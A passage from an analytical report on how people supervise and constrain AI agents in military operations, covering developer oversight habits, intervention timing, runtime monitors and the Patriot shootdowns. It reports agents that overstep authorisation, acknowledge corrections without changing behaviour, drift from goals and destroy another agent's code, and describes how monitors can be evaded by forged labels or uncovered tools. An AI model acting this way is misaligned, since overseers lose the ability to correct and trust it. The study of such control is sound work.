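She is more optimistic about armed forces than about most organisations, because they can control how their people train with a system and use it. But training depends on the system behaving consistently. Richard and colleagues point out that people can match their reliance to a system's performance only if that performance has a defined baseline. What a controller learns about an agent may no longer be true once its memory and tools have changed. Richard and colleagues left whether people can supervise such agents to later research, because answering that requires experiments on people as well as tests of software.

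### How software developers supervise agents

Software developers already supervise agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents such as Claude Code at least weekly for professional work, and most had at least seven years' programming experience.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. Others took less care, and some used the default settings. Afterwards they reviewed the result. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

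The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most never made a point of reading its stated reasoning, and they relied on rough signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. After each correction, developers felt they had to review the whole result again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

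Developers were slow to review code they had not written, and the agents produced a lot of it. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that the developers used to cope. The military equivalents in the table are analogies, not findings from the interviews.

| Shortcut | What it could miss | Possible military equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Steps that departed from the plan | Approving a course of action without checking which sources the subagents used |
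| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Faults the tests don't cover | Relying on an automatic check against a list of protected sites |
| Skimming results and summaries | A missing or wrong detail | Reading only the paragraph of explanation under each option |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Errors the person cannot recognise | Deferring to the agent about an unfamiliar network or region |

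Shortcuts in checking agents' work can look like careful review. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the answers more when they matched. Comparing answers this way helps only if the two agents make different mistakes.

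### Does this carry over to military staff?

The developers can probably supervise an agent better than most military controllers, since they understand the technology and can read what it produces. If even they skim its output, a duty officer with less technical knowledge seems unlikely to do better. Dhanorkar and colleagues also expect other users to have more difficulty.

However, the sample is small, and twelve of the seventeen participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do. Most of the tasks were short, which may be why so few people watched the agent. The interviews also rely on people's own accounts, so they don't measure how often people miss mistakes, and a developer who skims well might describe their habits in the same words as one who skims badly.

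How far the findings apply depends on the job. Army Cyber Command's staff, who check what agents have done on computer networks, have a job quite similar to a developer's. They can often rerun a search or restore a setting, just as a developer can rerun a test or go back to an earlier version. Someone who approves targets can't undo a strike, and may learn of a mistake weeks later or never. They also have no test suite that can establish whether a building is still a headquarters.

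Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are probably right, because nobody can read everything an agent does. But a software team can accept a few faults and repair them later. In an operation that could kill people, the commander should decide which shortcuts the staff may take, rather than leaving tired officers to invent their own.

### How many agents are too many?

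In the maze, at Fort Campbell and in the software companies, people managed more machines by giving less attention to each. Their focus shifted from single movements to overall strategy, from vehicles to plans, or from lines of code to test results. This works well when something else alerts them to trouble. The maze display flagged idle robots, a voice alert told the swarm commander that a survey had failed, and the developers relied on tests.

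Such alerts catch only failures that software can recognise. An agent that chooses a depot based on an old report may complete every step without an error message. None of these studies measured how often a supervisor would catch such mistakes, or how quickly that rate would fall as the number of agents rose. The maze experiment recorded the number of objects and the number of lost robots, and its robots never gave their operators false information. An evaluator could measure the detection rate by planting such errors in an exercise and having the same controllers look for them while supervising five agents, then ten, then twenty.

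For now, it seems safer to choose the number of vehicles for the worst ten minutes of a shift than for the average. Suppose that at 02:10 one of the lieutenant's aircraft is chasing a boat towards the terminal, another has found a second fast boat further south, and one of her uncrewed boats has stopped responding. Each problem needs four minutes of thought. Her average workload for the night will still look very low, but if she leaves the second fast boat until last, she will get to it after eight minutes. At 35 knots, it will have travelled more than eight kilometres by then.

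## When can a controller still intervene?

By the time the lieutenant turns her attention to the second fast boat, it may already be on the beach. The intervention window runs from when a person could first notice a problem until nobody can stop the action. To use the window, she has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, have the authority to order that response, and be able to reach the agent. The agent then has to change course while the action is still reversible.

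Suppose a controller's vehicles are allowed to report to her, and an alert sounds when an aircraft chasing a boat is two kilometres from the edge of an oil terminal's zone. At 90 kilometres an hour, the aircraft will reach the edge in 80 seconds. She takes 20 seconds to notice the alert, 30 to realise that the aircraft isn't going to turn, and 20 to get the duty commander's permission to abandon the chase. Her order takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the aircraft needs 10 to turn away. The total is 85 seconds, so the aircraft enters the zone even though nobody was slow. An alert at four kilometres would have allowed 160 seconds, and moving the alert is probably easier than training her to respond faster.

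If each of the six conditions held 95 per cent of the time and the failures were unrelated, all six would hold at once only about 74 per cent of the time. Real failures are often related. Jamming, for instance, blocks both the controller's orders and the reports that would have prompted her to send them.

### How each condition can fail

A controller may fail to notice a problem because it looks like everything else on the screen. For example, a network-defence agent might list forty routine changes overnight, then use the same colour and wording for a forty-first that takes the base's fuel system offline.

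Even if the controller notices unexpected behavior, she may not understand it well enough to choose a response. An aircraft that has left its sector may be processing its orders incorrectly or may be responding to something it detected, and calling it back is the right response only in the first case.

The person monitoring an agent may not be the commander and may lack the authority to overrule it. For example, a duty officer might see a planning agent move reconnaissance away from a port at 03:00 but have no right to stop it until the colonel wakes up. Even an officer with that authority may hesitate to use it if she expects to have to justify refusals but not approvals.

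A controller may also be unable to reach the agent. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 essay from a Canadian peace-research group, asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervising a drone fleet cannot intervene in real time. Even a brief loss of contact can matter. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

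An agent may receive an order and still not change what it does, as some of the goal-drift experiments and the interviews with software developers showed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond what people had authorised.

Finally, the agent may obey too late for the controller to undo its action. Information can be as hard to take back as a missile in flight. If a planning agent reports to an allied headquarters that a bridge is clear, the controller can send a correction a minute later, but by then a convoy may have left and switched off its radios.

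### Forty proposals an hour

Approval before each action seems to avoid most of these problems because nothing happens until the person agrees, but the person needs enough time for every decision. If a group of agents produces 40 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to review properly, one reviewer would have two hours of work every hour.

If the controller spends three minutes on each proposal, she reviews 20 of the 40 that arrive each hour, and the other 20 join a queue. After four hours, 80 are waiting, and a new proposal will wait four hours for review. A proposal to strike a mobile launcher would be useless by then, or dangerous if she approved it without checking whether the launcher had left.

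The controller can clear the queue by spending 90 seconds on each proposal. At that pace, she might check the location and the list of protected sites but not the date of the intelligence report. Her display would show 40 completed reviews an hour whether or not she checked the date.

Two reviewers could just handle the workload if neither took a break and no proposal took longer than three minutes. Three reviewers would each have 40 minutes of work an hour, which leaves some time for difficult cases. A commander could also cap the agents at 15 proposals an hour, or 45 minutes' work for one person, but the agents would be doing part of the review themselves if they chose which 15 to send.

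A controller could also check only a sample of the agent's actions. This may be reasonable for changes to firewall settings, but it is much harder to defend for strikes, because mistakes outside the sample can kill people before anyone looks.

If the commander doesn't decide, reviewers will probably first cut the time they spend on each proposal. A queue is visible and extra reviewers cost money, but a shorter review goes unnoticed unless the system records when each proposal was opened and approved.

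### What does a high approval rate mean?

A 98 per cent approval rate does not by itself show whether the system is excellent or the officer has stopped reading the proposals.

Two officers can approve the same share of agents' proposals and catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose each officer reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and approves 98 per cent. The first reads each proposal and rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 5 sound ones. The second signs almost everything and rejects 20 more or less at random, perhaps to look conscientious. She will most likely catch none of the wrong ones.

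Recording each rejection and the reason for it would help to tell the two officers apart. The first officer might write that a report was eleven days old, or that recent imagery showed ambulances outside the building, and an auditor could check both. The second officer's reasons would be vague or would fail such checks. The record would also show whether rejections become rarer towards the end of a shift, which would suggest fatigue rather than better proposals.

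Recording reasons takes little time when rejections are rare. At a minute each, 20 rejections take 20 minutes over 25 hours' worth of proposals. However, a form that appears only after a rejection makes approval the easier choice, and an officer prone to automation bias is already inclined to approve. With such a form, an officer who rejects nothing leaves no reasons to examine, so only planted errors would test her. The system could also ask for a short reason after a random selection of approvals.

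### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, crews operating the US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases, which are well documented, people had the final decision over an automated system and got it wrong. The Patriot contained nothing like a modern agent, but its operators, like an agent's controller, had to judge a machine's conclusion in very little time.

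The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

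The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path fit the criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of IFF if someone had loaded the codes.

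The crew also had little else to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

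Most of the conditions for intervention therefore held. The crew noticed the track, had the authority to decide under the rules of engagement, and needed no radio link to hold fire. But they lacked the information to see that the symbol was wrong. Waiting was the right choice here, but it might have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

British and American officials emphasised different causes. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and the battery's isolation. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Central Command also found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado,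 but the computer would still have applied the same broad criteria to the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to a Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The two batteries and the centre became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

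They were all detecting the same object. Each report confirmed only that something was there, but the operators took it as confirmation that the object was a missile. The summary does not explain why they mistook a jet for a missile. A similar problem can occur inside a single battery. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, said during the war that in heavy fighting both operators have exactly the same display and work together to confirm targets. The second operator can catch the first one's misreading of the screen, but not an error in what the screen shows.

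The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software, although there were about 4,000 friendly flights in the war for every enemy ballistic missile.

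Even a rare mistake is dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. If the software had misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, the 41,000 coalition flights would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles that the Patriots engaged. Almost a third of the alarms would have been friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But it thought the automatic design would be needed against a heavy missile attack, and it judged the missile defence a substantial success. The operators who shot down the Tornado could already hold fire, so more control would have helped them only if it had come with more information.

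Controllers can lose track of a situation even when they aren't isolated. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets from the aircraft carrier in its own strike group. The missiles hit the first jet over the Red Sea, forcing its crew to eject, and missed the second. The captain had a staffed command centre around him, but Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's conclusion that he "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

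### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hosted the hearing. Its hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the concerns.

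The five witnesses at the hearing included Steven Feldstein, who had earlier called the review time in the Iran war exceedingly small, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None was from the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

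Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right. Humans also decided to fire on the Tornado. The dispute is about how much time and information people have when they decide, and the Pentagon could settle much of it by publishing how long reviews take and how often they end in rejection.

### Can software measure the loss of control?

Most of these failures become obvious only afterwards. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring control continuously while agents work and restricting them automatically as control weakens. Its framework starts from six ways a commander can lose control of agents.

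In interpretive divergence, the agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend, perhaps because an enemy has planted misleading information. In correction absorption, the agent formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan, so its behaviour hardly changes. In belief resistance, the agent has collected so much evidence for a conclusion that it discounts the operator's contrary view.

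Commitment irreversibility occurs when small actions, each authorised, add up to something nobody can undo. State divergence occurs when the operator's understanding of what the agent is doing is out of date. In cascade severance, one agent behaves oddly and its neighbours respond defensively, which makes them look suspicious too, until the operator has lost control of the whole group. The NATO cyber agent that destroyed its neighbour's code because of a bad signature had taken the first step towards such a cascade. Sahoo would require the agent to report the anomaly to a person instead.

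Each failure has a measure between 0 and 1, where 1 is full control. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures, so high values on five cannot offset a low value on the other. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, and they need explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, they go into a preset safe state, such as returning to base or powering down.

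Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. The system also checks that agents still respond by occasionally sending probes, which are small, harmless orders that look like any other. A probe might require an agent to turn a secondary sensor slightly.

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The table gives the measures at four points in the mission.

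| Failure | What its measure tracks | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | Match between intended and actual reading of orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correction absorption | Change in behaviour after a correction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Belief resistance | Agreement between agent's and operator's assessments | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
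| Commitment irreversibility | Share of the irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| State divergence | Freshness of the last confirmed update | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cascade severance | Share of drones that respond and follow orders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control Quality Score** | Lowest of the six | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones accept the data. At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, and the system limits every drone to reversible actions. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. By minute 45, Sahoo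 writes, all the measures have recovered and the score is 0.86.

The last figure, an overall score of 0.86 at minute 45, doesn't follow from the others. Under the irreversibility budget, each action adds between 0 (such as reading a database) and 1 (such as transmitting a weapons release) to a running total, and the agent must stop and ask when the total reaches its budget. Each drone has a budget of 5, and the fraction left at minute 33 is 0.71, so a drone has used 1.45. An overall score of 0.86 requires every measure to be at least 0.86, so the drone can have used no more than 0.70, but a running total cannot fall. The commander must have reset the count or raised the budget to more than 10. The narrative mentions neither, although an appendix allows commanders to authorise replenishment. Without replenishment, the score at minute 45 would be 0.71 at best, and the drones would still be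 under closer monitoring.

Two minor figures also seem inconsistent. Sahoo divides the drone's response to a correction by a target. The score of 0.67 at minute 28 implies a target of 0.6, but the values at minutes 0 and 33 imply a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the edge of the next level down. The last measure stays at 1.00 while one drone in eight disobeys, but it should presumably drop to 0.88.

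These slips would be easy to correct, but the budget has a more serious problem. An agent that has spent just over 40 per cent of it falls below 0.6 and may then take only reversible actions, so it would hardly ever reach the point where it should stop and ask. On a long mission, even a perfectly obedient agent would appear to be slipping out of control simply because it had acted. Limiting irreversible actions separately from the overall score would avoid this.

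The belief resistance measure has a different weakness. It compares the agent's assessment with the operator's, so it misses errors they share. In the Patriot battery, the computer and the crew both misidentified the Tornado as a missile, so the measure would have been close to perfect when they fired.

The framework also adds to the controller's workload. The drones report every 15 minutes, and if each sends its own summary, the commander receives 32 an hour. At two minutes each, these would take 64 minutes to review, even when nothing has gone wrong. When the score drops, the system requires more checks at the time when the commander is busiest. Sahoo recognises the workload problem and the risk that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to take the drones out of action.

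The proposed framework has not been tested. Sahoo invented the drone mission and its scores, and says that the measures still need calibration against real systems. Some parts look useful even if the overall score fails testing. A commander could use the probes, the external restrictions and the measurement of how much a correction changes behaviour without calculating the overall score.

### When contact is lost

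An enemy will try to break the communications link that probes and corrections depend on. A designer can program an agent to stop, return, or continue within limits if it loses contact.

Stopping an agent immediately can cause harm. It may be the safest choice for a ground vehicle on an empty track, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. One of the lieutenant's boats, with its engine off, could drift into the oil terminal's zone or lie unlit across a shipping lane. A network-defence agent that halts halfway through moving work to a spare server might leave both machines out of service and the intruder still inside. For each task, the designer has to find the points at which an agent can stop without causing harm, and let it reach the next such point before it stops.

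Returning to base after losing contact suits aircraft, which have to land eventually. The route home still has to avoid the terminal, and an enemy might follow an aircraft to its base. If every vehicle returns as soon as it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can also clear the coast of patrols for the night.

An agent that continues within limits keeps the mission going, but nobody can correct it, so the outcome depends on how well somebody chose the limits beforehand. This is easier to accept for surveillance than for strikes. Sahoo's rule for a missed update is a compromise that lets the agent continue with reversible actions only. Even reversible actions can have effects that can't be undone. An aircraft following a boat can turn back at any time, but it can't recover the fuel it used or the half-hour in which nobody watched its sector.

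On a radio-silent watch, the vehicles can't easily tell whether the lieutenant has nothing to say or a jammer is blocking her. She could broadcast a short authenticated signal every ten minutes, and a vehicle that missed three in a row would switch to its fallback. An enemy who worked out the rule could then trigger the fallback by jamming for half an hour, so she should choose a fallback she could accept even if the enemy decided when it began. Her aircraft might finish their current pass and go home one at a time by a route around the terminal, while the boats keep patrolling without chasing anything.

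## Can control be exercised before deployment?

The lieutenant is controlling her fleet hours before anything goes wrong when she picks a fallback that she could accept even if the enemy chose when to trigger it. Some writers think most human control over autonomous systems should work this way. In their view, people make the most important choices during design, authorisation and mission planning, and someone watching the system operate can add little.

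These moments may be years apart. An engineer sets 25 knots as the speed of a "fast" boat before anyone knows which coast the fleet will watch. A senior officer authorises the fleet for night patrols months ahead. The lieutenant draws the forbidden zone at 19:00, using that evening's forecast and shipping movements. All three act before deployment, but the lieutenant knows far more about the coming night than the engineer did.

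### Control at the moment of design

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the main control over a combat algorithm comes "at the moment of design". Last-minute human overrides, he says, are the least reliable way to correct the algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short, information is poor and the result is often irreversible.

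In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but offers little else. Soldiers who see such a van look at how it moves, when it appears and whether it behaves differently from local traffic. Santoro reasons that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, that is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

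Someone also has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of attacking something harmless. Suppose software gives every van a threat score, and 10 vans in 1,000 carry explosives. A low threshold might flag 9 of the 10 along with 50 harmless vans, while a high threshold might flag only 6 of the 10 along with 5 harmless vans. Santoro wants this balance set in advance in doctrine and the rules of engagement, because soldiers under pressure cannot set it consistently.

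The Tornado shootdown supports part of his argument. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while the engineers who wrote the missile criteria had much longer, and criteria based on Iraq's known missiles might have saved the aircraft. But the broad criteria were also a human choice made during design, and nobody corrected them in time even though they were wrong for that war.

Santoro still wants operators to watch the system, but for signs of general breakdown rather than errors in single decisions. They would step in if engagements drifted from the expected pattern. He doesn't specify how much drift is acceptable, or how operators would learn that a strike had been wrong.

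A pattern of errors can also take many strikes to show. Suppose the policy allows one wrong strike in 100, but the real rate is five in 100. After 20 strikes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one was wrong. One wrong strike would be weak evidence of a higher rate, though, because even at the allowed rate there is about an 18 per cent chance of at least one error in 20 strikes. Several more people may die before an operator sees a clear pattern.

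### Synthesized Command and Control

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano propose a model, Synthesized Command and Control or SYNTHComm, that builds the commander's choices into the software itself. They argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Requiring approval for every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. Their model instead translates the commander's intent into constraints and weighting functions, which strengthen or weaken different kinds of behaviour as conditions change.

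The model treats an agent's behaviour like a sound made up of low and high notes. A(f) is the agent's activity at each frequency f. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. W(f) is the weight that the commander's guidance gives to each frequency. Applying W to A produces S(f), the system's actual behaviour. In signal processing, applying a weight in this way normally means multiplying at each frequency:

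S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

On the coastal watch, the patrol pattern would be a low-frequency part of the fleet's behaviour, and turning towards each new contact would be a high-frequency part. With weights of 1 for low frequencies and 0.3 for high ones, the fleet would keep its patrol pattern but react less to contacts.

Annett and Giordano give no method for measuring the frequency of a decision or calculating A(f) from a log of tool calls. They also use S(f) to mean actual behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram.

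The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether the change is good. Swerving to avoid a collision is quick but desirable. The goal drift in the trading experiments built up over many steps, so a filter that preserves slow changes might let it through. The lieutenant has forbidden entry into the oil terminal's zone, but a lower weight only makes entry less likely. Constraints would have to enforce the ban, and the article contains no example of a constraint.

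Annett and Giordano are developing a version that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A boat doing 23 knots might count as 0.7 "fast" instead of not fast at all. This would soften the cut-off at 25 knots, but someone would still have to choose the curve that converts speed to a score and decide what the fleet should do about a boat that scores 0.7.

The controller's role in the model is also unsettled. In their April 2026 essay, Annett and Giordano gave SYNTHComm mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, decision logs for auditors, and deeper human involvement when risks were high. They conceded that higher autonomy removes deliberation from the point of action. The May article, published a week later, doesn't mention the checkpoints and places human influence in design, configuration and accountability. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in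 Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) has since defined roles for commanders, staffs and AI at each stage of the US Army's planning process.

### Limits that software can enforce

A mission envelope is a more concrete way to fix choices in advance. Richard and colleagues compare it with a self-driving car's operational design domain, which is the weather, road types and speeds that the developer declares the car can handle. Testers draw scenarios from that domain and can report how much of it they have covered. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is harder to describe than a road, and that an enemy will try to push the agent outside the conditions its designers described.

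A list of permitted types of action is a poor way to define an agent's envelope, because actions of the same type can differ greatly in risk. In one hypothetical case, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who samples one case of each type may try only the harmless one. The envelope must specify who may authorise which change, because otherwise only the agent's tools limit its authority.

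An executable constraint turns a line of the envelope into a check that separate software runs before an action takes effect. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule checks the agent's current state and proposed action, and triggers a response if it finds a violation. The response might be a fixed safe action or an instruction to the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider returns part of the decision to the software that caused the problem.

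Separate checks are useful because an agent that usually obeys will still break rules if it acts often enough. Suppose an agent follows a rule in 99.9 per cent of its actions and takes 1,000 actions a night. If the failures are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a night without breaking the rule.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that enforced physical limits on a modified F-16. Engineers installed it between the pilot's commands and the flight controls. The filter continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft switched to a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. While that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft well inside its limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, and it can take over completely.

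In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human flew the jet in these tests, so they don't show how well the filter would work with an AI pilot. But the filter works from the aircraft's motion and the commands it receives, so it may matter little whether a human or an AI gives those commands.

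A similar filter could guard the oil terminal. An aircraft flying at 90 kilometres an hour and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 110 metres, so in calm air the filter could still turn it away 150 metres from the edge, whereas the lieutenant's alert in the earlier example came too late at two kilometres.

Checks on single actions miss violations that develop over several steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition. The aircraft is then about to cross the front line. Each step is permissible by itself, but together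 they would misuse the medical emblem.

Their system has three monitors, one for places, one for the order and timing of events, and one for the meaning of text. It tests each proposed action on a copy of its model of the world and lets the action proceed only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it. In simulations of two military tasks and one civilian one, the three monitors together stopped every attack without an observed false alarm, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through. In a separate simulation, an agent with no knowledge of the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitors and in none with them. In four out of five missions where the monitors refused an action, the agent went on to reach a permitted outcome.

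Kekatos and colleagues found that protection fails if the agent has a tool the monitors don't cover, or if someone can forge the evidence. If the manifest had called the ammunition "medical stores", the text monitor would presumably have accepted it.

### What these limits settle on the coastal watch

The lieutenant could use such tools to close many of the gaps in her order before the fleet leaves harbour.

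| Open question | What she can fix beforehand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the terminal's zone? | Its coordinates, its height and a safety margin | Whether to enter it in an emergency |
| What is a fast boat? | Anything above 25 knots except the evening ferry | A slow boat that behaves suspiciously |
| What does "watch" mean? | No stretch of coast goes unseen for more than 40 minutes | Which stretch to neglect if an aircraft breaks down |
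| What does "radio silence" allow? | One short message per sighting, with all other transmissions blocked | Whether a particular sighting justifies revealing the fleet |
| Which instruction gives way? | The zone comes first, then silence, then fast boats | A case where she would reverse that order |

Engineers in other fields enforce similar limits. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) covers keep-out zones and communication windows, and describes guardrails that switch to a scripted backup when the autonomous controller behaves unacceptably. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that looks several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the mission impossible to finish. On a coastal patrol, such a monitor could reject a chase that would leave too little fuel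 to complete the patrol.

Prohibitions are easier to enforce than duties. The autopilot can prevent entry to the zone, but when a subagent neglects fast boats, there may be no forbidden action to block. A monitor could compare sightings with chases, but it can't count boats the cameras missed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that software cannot directly monitor every property engineers have verified.

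Adding rules also creates more possible conflicts. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and although a single ranked list determines which rule in each pair takes priority, the lieutenant is unlikely to have imagined every pair in conflict. She could at least simulate the most likely conflicts and change the ranking if she disliked the results.

### Permission in stages, with an end date

Staged fielding gives an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Army Cyber Command does this when it moves agents from a sandbox to its live network. The lieutenant's fleet might first propose patrols for a human crew to carry out. It might then patrol with its radios on while she watches, then in radio silence for two hours, and later for a whole night.

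A clean record justifies less confidence than it may seem to. If the fleet completes 30 nights without a breach, that supports about 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 10 per cent a night. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean nights. These figures assume that the nights are alike and that the agent stays the same. Thirty quiet nights with the radios on are weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a chase with the radios off, and a model update could make the record out of date.

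For this reason, an authorisation should also expire. Richard and colleagues treat fielding an agent as a decision that commanders have to keep making, with stated expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The fleet's permission might lapse after three months, or as soon as someone changes the model, adds a subagent or connects a new database. An authority could approve a limited range of changes in advance to avoid a full re-examination after every small one, an approach that Richard and colleagues take partly from medical device regulation.

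An authorisation's expiry is harder to trigger when the agent changes through its own memory. One method keeps a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically gives it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the two respond differently, the live agent has changed. But nobody has established how large a difference should end the authorisation. Some difference may be desirable, since the agent's memory is meant to improve its later decisions.

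### Can testing justify this trust?

Limits and staged permissions depend on evidence that the agent will behave in service as it did in tests. Richard and colleagues examined whether current testing methods can provide that evidence. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. The practices covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, and ranged from component tests to monitoring after deployment. They also held about a dozen interviews with people working in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

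An assurance case has three parts. The claim is what must be true of the system, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the claim might be that a fleet stays out of a terminal's zone, and the evidence 200 simulated patrols without a breach. The argument would then need to include reasons to believe that simulated patrols are a good guide to real ones.

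The researchers found eight assumptions behind established testing methods and sorted them into four groups. For three of the groups, they worked out ten narrower claims that a tester might be able to support.

| Group | What established methods assume | Claims a tester might support |
|---|---|---|
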